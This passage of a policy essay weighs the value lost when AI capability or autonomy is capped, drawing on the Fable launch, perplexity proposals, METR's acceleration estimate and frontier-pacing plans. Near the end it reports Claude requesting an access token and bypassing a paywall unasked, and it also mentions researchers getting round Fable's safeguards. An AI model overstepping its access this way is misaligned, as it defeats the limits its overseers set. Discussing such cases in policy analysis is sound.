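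More precise classifiers can't eliminate this remaining loss, because the same knowledge can be used to heal or to harm. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic parts of a snake venom, and a classifier given only their questions might reasonably have blocked them. Anthropic has opened a verification program that checks the person as well as the question, and gives life scientists access to its models with looser limits on biology. This recovers value for the scientists it accepts, but they have to apply, and others remain under the cap.

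The cap on cybersecurity became less accurate before it improved. A government order took Fable offline, and when it returned on July 1, it had a stricter classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Axios reported that version 5.1, released in September, would reduce cybersecurity interventions by about 60 percent per session for some users.

Releasing a model with an imprecise cap can still be better than waiting for an accurate one. Anthropic estimated that building better safeguards first would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. Waiting for the August biology update would have left everyone without the model for about two months, including the great majority whose sessions never triggered a fallback. Most users would have lost more from that delay than they did from the excess blocking. Biologists would have lost little by waiting, since they were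 getting Opus's answers anyway.

### The withdrawal in June

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

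This was a pause rather than a cap, but it shows what customers did when they lost Anthropic's best model for 19 days. They could still use Anthropic's other models, so they lost only the difference between Fable and the next best option. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable in three days. A similar order a year later, after companies had built products around the model, might have caused much larger losses.

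No public figure exists for the revenue Anthropic lost. According to the Financial Times article, the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's restriction, and then recovered. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public lists the episode as a business risk, but Business Standard's account of the filing, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), mentions no estimate of the loss.

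Other data also suggest a modest effect. Vercel, which routes programmers' requests to many AI models, found that Anthropic received more than 60 percent of Vercel customers' spending in every month from December 2025 to July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by the payments company Ramp, reports that 43.5 percent of the American businesses Ramp tracks paid for Anthropic's products in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Anthropic could still have lost revenue if spending on all AI models fell in June or if existing customers bought less.

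The withdrawal may have affected investors more than customers. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by a forecaster at the research company FutureSearch, models Anthropic's finances before and after the order. The central forecast of yearly revenue by May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the low end of the range for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's estimates of risk, not measured losses, but they suggest that the power to switch off a product can reduce its value to investors even if nobody uses that power again.

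### How much businesses wanted the best model

Many businesses don't choose the most capable model available, so a mild limit on capability would not constrain them. In July 2026, Fable accounted for 8 percent of spending on Anthropic's models by companies using Ramp, and the older Opus 4.8 for 28 percent, according to figures that Willison reproduces. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Fable's share had reached 11 percent two months after its release and then stalled.

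Price explains much of this. Fable costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Opus 5 is nearly as capable and costs about half as much. Some companies have also made cheaper models the default for their staff. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent, and businesses said that standard models performed well enough.

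A cap on ability just below Fable's level would therefore not have affected most of this spending. The loss could still be large for the minority who needed Fable. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that Fable had completed a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Spending also understates a model's value to customers who would have paid more for it. And Fable's limits may have reduced demand. When it returned in July, subscribers could use it for only part of their weekly allowance, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints about this too.

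These figures also come from a market in which slightly weaker models were cheap and nearly as good as stronger ones. A model held to a fixed cap would fall further behind if uncapped models kept improving.

### From reading to acting

Developers can limit an AI agent's autonomy without making the underlying model less able. They can give the agent only the permissions its task requires, confine it to a sealed-off computer, make it ask before taking important actions, or let a person interrupt it at any time. They can also withhold tools, which reduces what Stein calls the agent's action space, the set of things it can do.

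Users have been widening that action space, and the share of use going to tools that change something has more than doubled. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. These are harder to limit than a tool built for one job. A company can cap spending on a payment tool, but an agent that controls a browser can reach any payment page its user can.

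Most tools that let agents act support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Agents also help make new tools. The share of new tool packages that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Withholding tools from an agent that can write its own will limit the agent only if the developer also restricts the code it can run.

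The move toward agents that can act shows that many programmers prefer them, but not how much those programmers would lose without them. Letting an agent edit a file directly may save only the few seconds it takes to copy and paste its suggestion, while delegating a week of work may save the whole week. Stein's download counts don't distinguish between these cases. Stein cites a survey of 306 people who had put agents to work, which found that most of these agents handled tasks with few steps, so small savings may have been more common.

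To measure how much value is lost by capping autonomy, researchers would have to give similar jobs to people using AI as an assistant and to agents working alone, then compare the time, the quality and the cost of fixing mistakes. Stein's figures don't include this comparison, and Stripe's example compares an agent with engineers working by hand. Anthropic's work on protein design comes closer. Experts using Mythos 5 sped up parts of the process about tenfold, and the model matched or beat skilled people when it worked without human help. But the launch post doesn't compare the model working alone with experts assisted by it. Sytsma's growth model had to rely on assumptions about the difference between assisted people and agents working alone.

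## Where AI resembles the three industries and where it does not

How far the losses found for robots, trucks and trading carry over to AI depends on whether a cap can limit the quantity that causes the harm, whether the value above the cap keeps growing, how much of that value depends on being ahead of competitors, and whether users can switch to an uncapped supplier. AI resembles the three industries fairly well when a cap limits a specific action, such as making a payment, but poorly when a cap holds a whole model at a fixed level of ability.

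### Finding a quantity to cap

Rob limits are set in newtons because force injures a trapped hand, and truck limits are set in kilometers an hour because a faster truck hits harder. An inspector can check either one with an instrument. But autonomy and generality in AI have no agreed unit. Scales such as those of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel or Mitchell and colleagues rank systems, but they don't measure how much more harm a system could do at one level than at the level below. Two inspectors might also place the same coding agent at different levels.

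OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a unit for ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use the results to inform shared safety standards. If a model gives a probability p₁ to the first token of a sample, p₂ to the second and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

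A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki reasons that models get their intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers' other methods mostly put that intelligence to use.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that a model's perplexity depends on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is −500 for both. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are e² ≈ 7.4 and e^2.5 ≈ 12.2. Developers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and agreeing on a text. It is harder to answer O'Shei's other objection, that perplexity doesn't track autonomy or the misuse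 of tools and so can't predict what an agent will do with access to someone's accounts.

Ability can also rise while perplexity stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At a given perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did among the best open-weight models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Developers under such a cap would also put more effort into the methods it doesn't cover, so the slowdown could be smaller.

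A cap doesn't have to measure danger perfectly. Engineers could correct the formula for a robot's speed by measuring actual impacts, but nobody has a comparable measurement of harm to correct a limit on perplexity. Still, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a cap than computing power. Much of the recent acceleration in AI seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss.

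| What the cap limits | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payments or messages | Dollars, number sent | Covers only the tools that the cap controls |
| Computing power for training | Number of calculations | Better methods get more ability from the same computing |
| Perplexity | Prediction error on an agreed text | Later training still raises ability |
| Autonomy or generality | None agreed | Inspectors can disagree |

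A spending limit on an agent is the closest match to a force limit on a robot, because the harm and the cap are both measured in dollars. It makes sense to judge each use of an agent separately, as in the 2025 robot standard, because a company can specify what an agent may do with its payroll system much more precisely than anyone can specify how autonomous the agent is.

### A fixed cap and a moving frontier

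A speed limiter reduces the distance a truck covers by the same share every year, but an AI model under a fixed cap falls further behind the best uncapped models as long as developers keep improving them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast this can happen. METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

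At that pace, a model capped at Anthropic's best level of October 2025 would, a year later, have been almost two years of ordinary progress behind. The figure is uncertain, since other ways of analyzing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that software can grade. Programming includes many such tasks, so even an acceleration limited to them would matter a great deal to customers.

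The gap could also widen faster each year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her argument has four steps:

1. Progress depends on computing power and on better methods. If only the methods improved faster, they had to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
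2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' output.
3. AI must therefore have sped the researchers up by a factor of four to nine.
4. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the factor needed today is higher, perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If better models speed researchers up further, progress could compound. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

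Ability and value can grow at very different rates, however. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, puts the growth in one kind of ability at about tenfold a year. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, the length of coding task that AI could complete doubled every 3.5 months, with length measured by how long a person would need. Suppose the value of the best model rises in proportion to that length raised to the power e, while a capped model keeps the value it had at the start. After t months,

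share lost = 1 − 2^(−et/3.5).

| e | Extra value when task length doubles | Loss after 1 year | Loss after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 45% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 21% | 51% |

Nobody has measured e, and a trend this steep may not last three years. But the table shows why evidence from trucks is a poor guide to a permanent AI cap. Even if value responds weakly to ability, a fixed cap that destroys no value at first can eventually destroy most of it.

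In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to expect AI's value to respond weakly to its capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. For example, clinical trials may still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. As long as researchers have more promising drugs than they can test, capping AI's ability to find new ones would delay few cures.

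Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as problems to solve. If regulators found a safe way to test more drugs by computer simulation, patients would benefit sooner, and a cap on discovery would then destroy more value. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is a good reason to doubt that progress will compound as fast as simple extrapolation suggests, though it doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks.

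### Being ahead and being useful

Some of the value of a better AI model is clearly positional. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If all of them waited six weeks, none would lose its place.

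The rest of the value doesn't come from being ahead of rivals. Investors lost almost nothing when an exchange delayed fast traders by 350 microseconds, but AI users who wait six more weeks for a better model lose six weeks of its benefits. Suppose an early launch would bring a developer an extra $1 billion, $800 million from rivals' customers and $200 million from new uses. If every developer waited, the $800 million would stay with the rivals. Society would lose the value of the new uses, including any value to customers above the price they paid. The developer's loss could therefore be much larger or smaller than society's.

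Medicine is the clearest case where AI's value doesn't depend on which developer is ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. A patient benefits equally whichever company's model helped to find the drug, so a cap that delayed the cure would harm that patient just as much if it slowed all developers equally.

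Military AI and computer security fall in between. A defender wants to find a software flaw before an attacker does, so slowing both sides equally may leave the defender about as safe as before. If only the defender slows down, the cap harms society as well as the defender. Speed bumps could be useful on a single exchange, but a cap on military AI that binds only one country may be worse than no cap.

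The form of a cap also affects which companies gain. A shared delay preserves the leader's advantage, whereas a fixed ceiling lets rivals catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, who runs it, called for slowing it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Large trucking companies likewise campaigned for a speed cap that they already met. Anthropic's voluntary delay is some evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere, but not that the leading company should choose the rules.

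### Switching to an uncapped model

A trucker who dislikes Ontario's law can avoid the province, but freight for Toronto still has to go there. AI users can switch suppliers without moving anything, or download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. Such models are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability.

That gap limits how much a user can lose. Suppose a government capped closed models at today's level but left open-weight models alone. At their current pace of improvement, open-weight models would reach the cap in 3 to 12 months, though they might take longer if their developers had no better models to learn from. Once they caught up, users could switch to them and avoid most of any further loss, but the cap would no longer protect anyone from the dangers of more capable models. Extending the cap to open-weight models would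 preserve more of the safety benefit but increase the loss to users.

National law has a similar weakness. A government can inspect data centers and companies in its own territory, but it can't easily recall a model file that people abroad have already copied. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. He therefore wants tighter export controls alongside American limits. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available and put more emphasis on making society resilient to their misuse.

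AI systems can also get round restrictions themselves, which has no parallel in the three industries. Bot Mutiny reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude requested an access token and bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. The designer of a cap for an AI agent therefore has to prevent both the user and the agent from getting round it.

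### Slowing down together

Developers have a reason to want limits that bind everyone, since much of the harm to a developer from slowing down comes from falling behind. Governments could impose such limits on truckers, and exchanges could do so for traders. AI developers have so far relied mostly on public appeals and voluntary steps. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

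Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for a federal law but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarizes it, the law would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally;
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block training as well as release;
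- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
- a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- thresholds of ability that a model could pass only with matching gains in safety and security.

The thresholds would avoid the main problem with a fixed cap, because the limit would rise as safety improved. They would still need a unit for measuring ability, and Amodei credits OpenAI for its work on perplexity.

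The waiting period is the closest to a speed limiter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic has adopted 14. The article attributes the difference partly to investor pressure. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, and it can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

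A wait costs less research than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research f times as fast as the previous one, a wait of W days delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/f) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20–30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30–45 days |
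| 10 times | 13 days | 54–81 days |

The rule therefore causes little delay when a new model barely helps with research and more when it would speed research up dramatically, just as a speed limiter affects only the trucks that would otherwise go fast. But the delay can never be longer than the wait. If new models began to arrive every few weeks, a 14-day wait would slow them much less than a 90-day wait.

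Agreements between companies carry a legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for an exemption.

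Whatever its legal merits, the suit reflects a difference from trading, where investors could gain when an exchange slowed the race. AI customers get better models sooner because developers compete, so they stand to lose if developers agree to stop. A law that applied to all developers would reduce the legal risk, since they wouldn't have to make an agreement with one another, but customers would still have to wait longer for better models.

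### A sample of survivors

A more basic reason to distrust any lesson from these industries is that caps tend to survive where they destroy little value, so a study of existing caps will underestimate the loss from caps in general. Suppose ten industries try a cap, and it destroys 5 percent of the value in the first, 15 percent in the second, and so on up to 95 percent in the tenth. The average loss is 50 percent. If industries abandon every cap that destroys more than 30 percent, only three caps remain, with an average loss of 15 percent.

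Regulators also choose a cap's level partly to keep its cost low. The Canadian provinces, for example, chose a speed that most trucks already kept to. A government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to set the cap where the danger begins, no matter how valuable the abilities above that point were.

Some of the evidence is less vulnerable to this bias. The American estimates of what slower trucks would cost are for a cap that never took effect. The robot experiment timed the same arm under different limits, so its result doesn't depend on which factories kept their caps. But the researchers chose a task that a person and a robot could reasonably share, and nobody would run the same test on a press that needs ten times the permitted force. The bias can also run the other way, because a cheap cap may not attract the lawsuits and studies that an expensive one does.

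The selection problem is worse for AI because nobody can test what a more capable model would have done if a strict legal cap stops developers from building it. With trucks, anyone can drive one at 115 km/h and compare it with one limited to 105. The three industries mostly capped machines whose full performance engineers already knew. Their experience is therefore more useful for predicting how the loss depends on the task, and how users will respond, than for estimating the average loss from capping AI.

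### Predictions for limited AI

The percentages below are predictions of the gross loss, as a share of the value the same users would get from the uncapped system. They are judgments based on the earlier evidence and formulas.

| If a cap... | Expected loss | Likely workaround |
|---|---|---|
| blocks rare, high-stakes actions, such as large payments | Under 5% | Splitting one action into several smaller ones |
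| sends a sensitive subject to an older model, for users who seldom ask about it | Under 5% | Rewording the question |
| does the same for specialists in that subject | 30% or more | Applying for vetted access, or changing supplier |
| makes a person approve every step of work that AI does much faster | Over half | Approving without reading, or switching approval off |
| holds only closed models at a fixed level | Limited by the lead over open-weight models | Moving to open-weight or foreign models |
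| holds all models at a fixed level for three years or more | Over half, if value keeps rising with ability | Adding scaffolding and improving later training |
| delays the use of new models in AI research | Small at first, then larger if progress compounds | Making many small improvements, or calling the research safety work |

The last workaround depends on the proposal's wording. If the wait applies only to a significantly more capable model, a developer can keep each new model just below that threshold, much as some Ontario truckers drove just below the speed at which the law presumed tampering. Developers would also be tempted to do capability work under the exemption for safety research, because many methods that make a model more reliable also make it more capable.

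A cap should also destroy little value where AI's work has to wait for something slower, such as a clinical trial or a court date. If an organization removes that bottleneck, the same cap should destroy more. Where a cap makes a new use possible, as a spending limit might for agents that shop, it could add more value than it destroys, even at the start.

Three observations would count against these predictions. If firms that kept a person approving every step matched the output and quality of rivals whose agents worked alone, even as models became much faster, the case for caps would be stronger than the table suggests. If businesses that rarely made large payments switched from agents with spending limits to agents without them, small caps would destroy more value than they appear to. And if customers of a model that stayed the same for two years still paid almost as much for it as for the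 newest one, a fixed cap would destroy far less value than the growth in ability implies.
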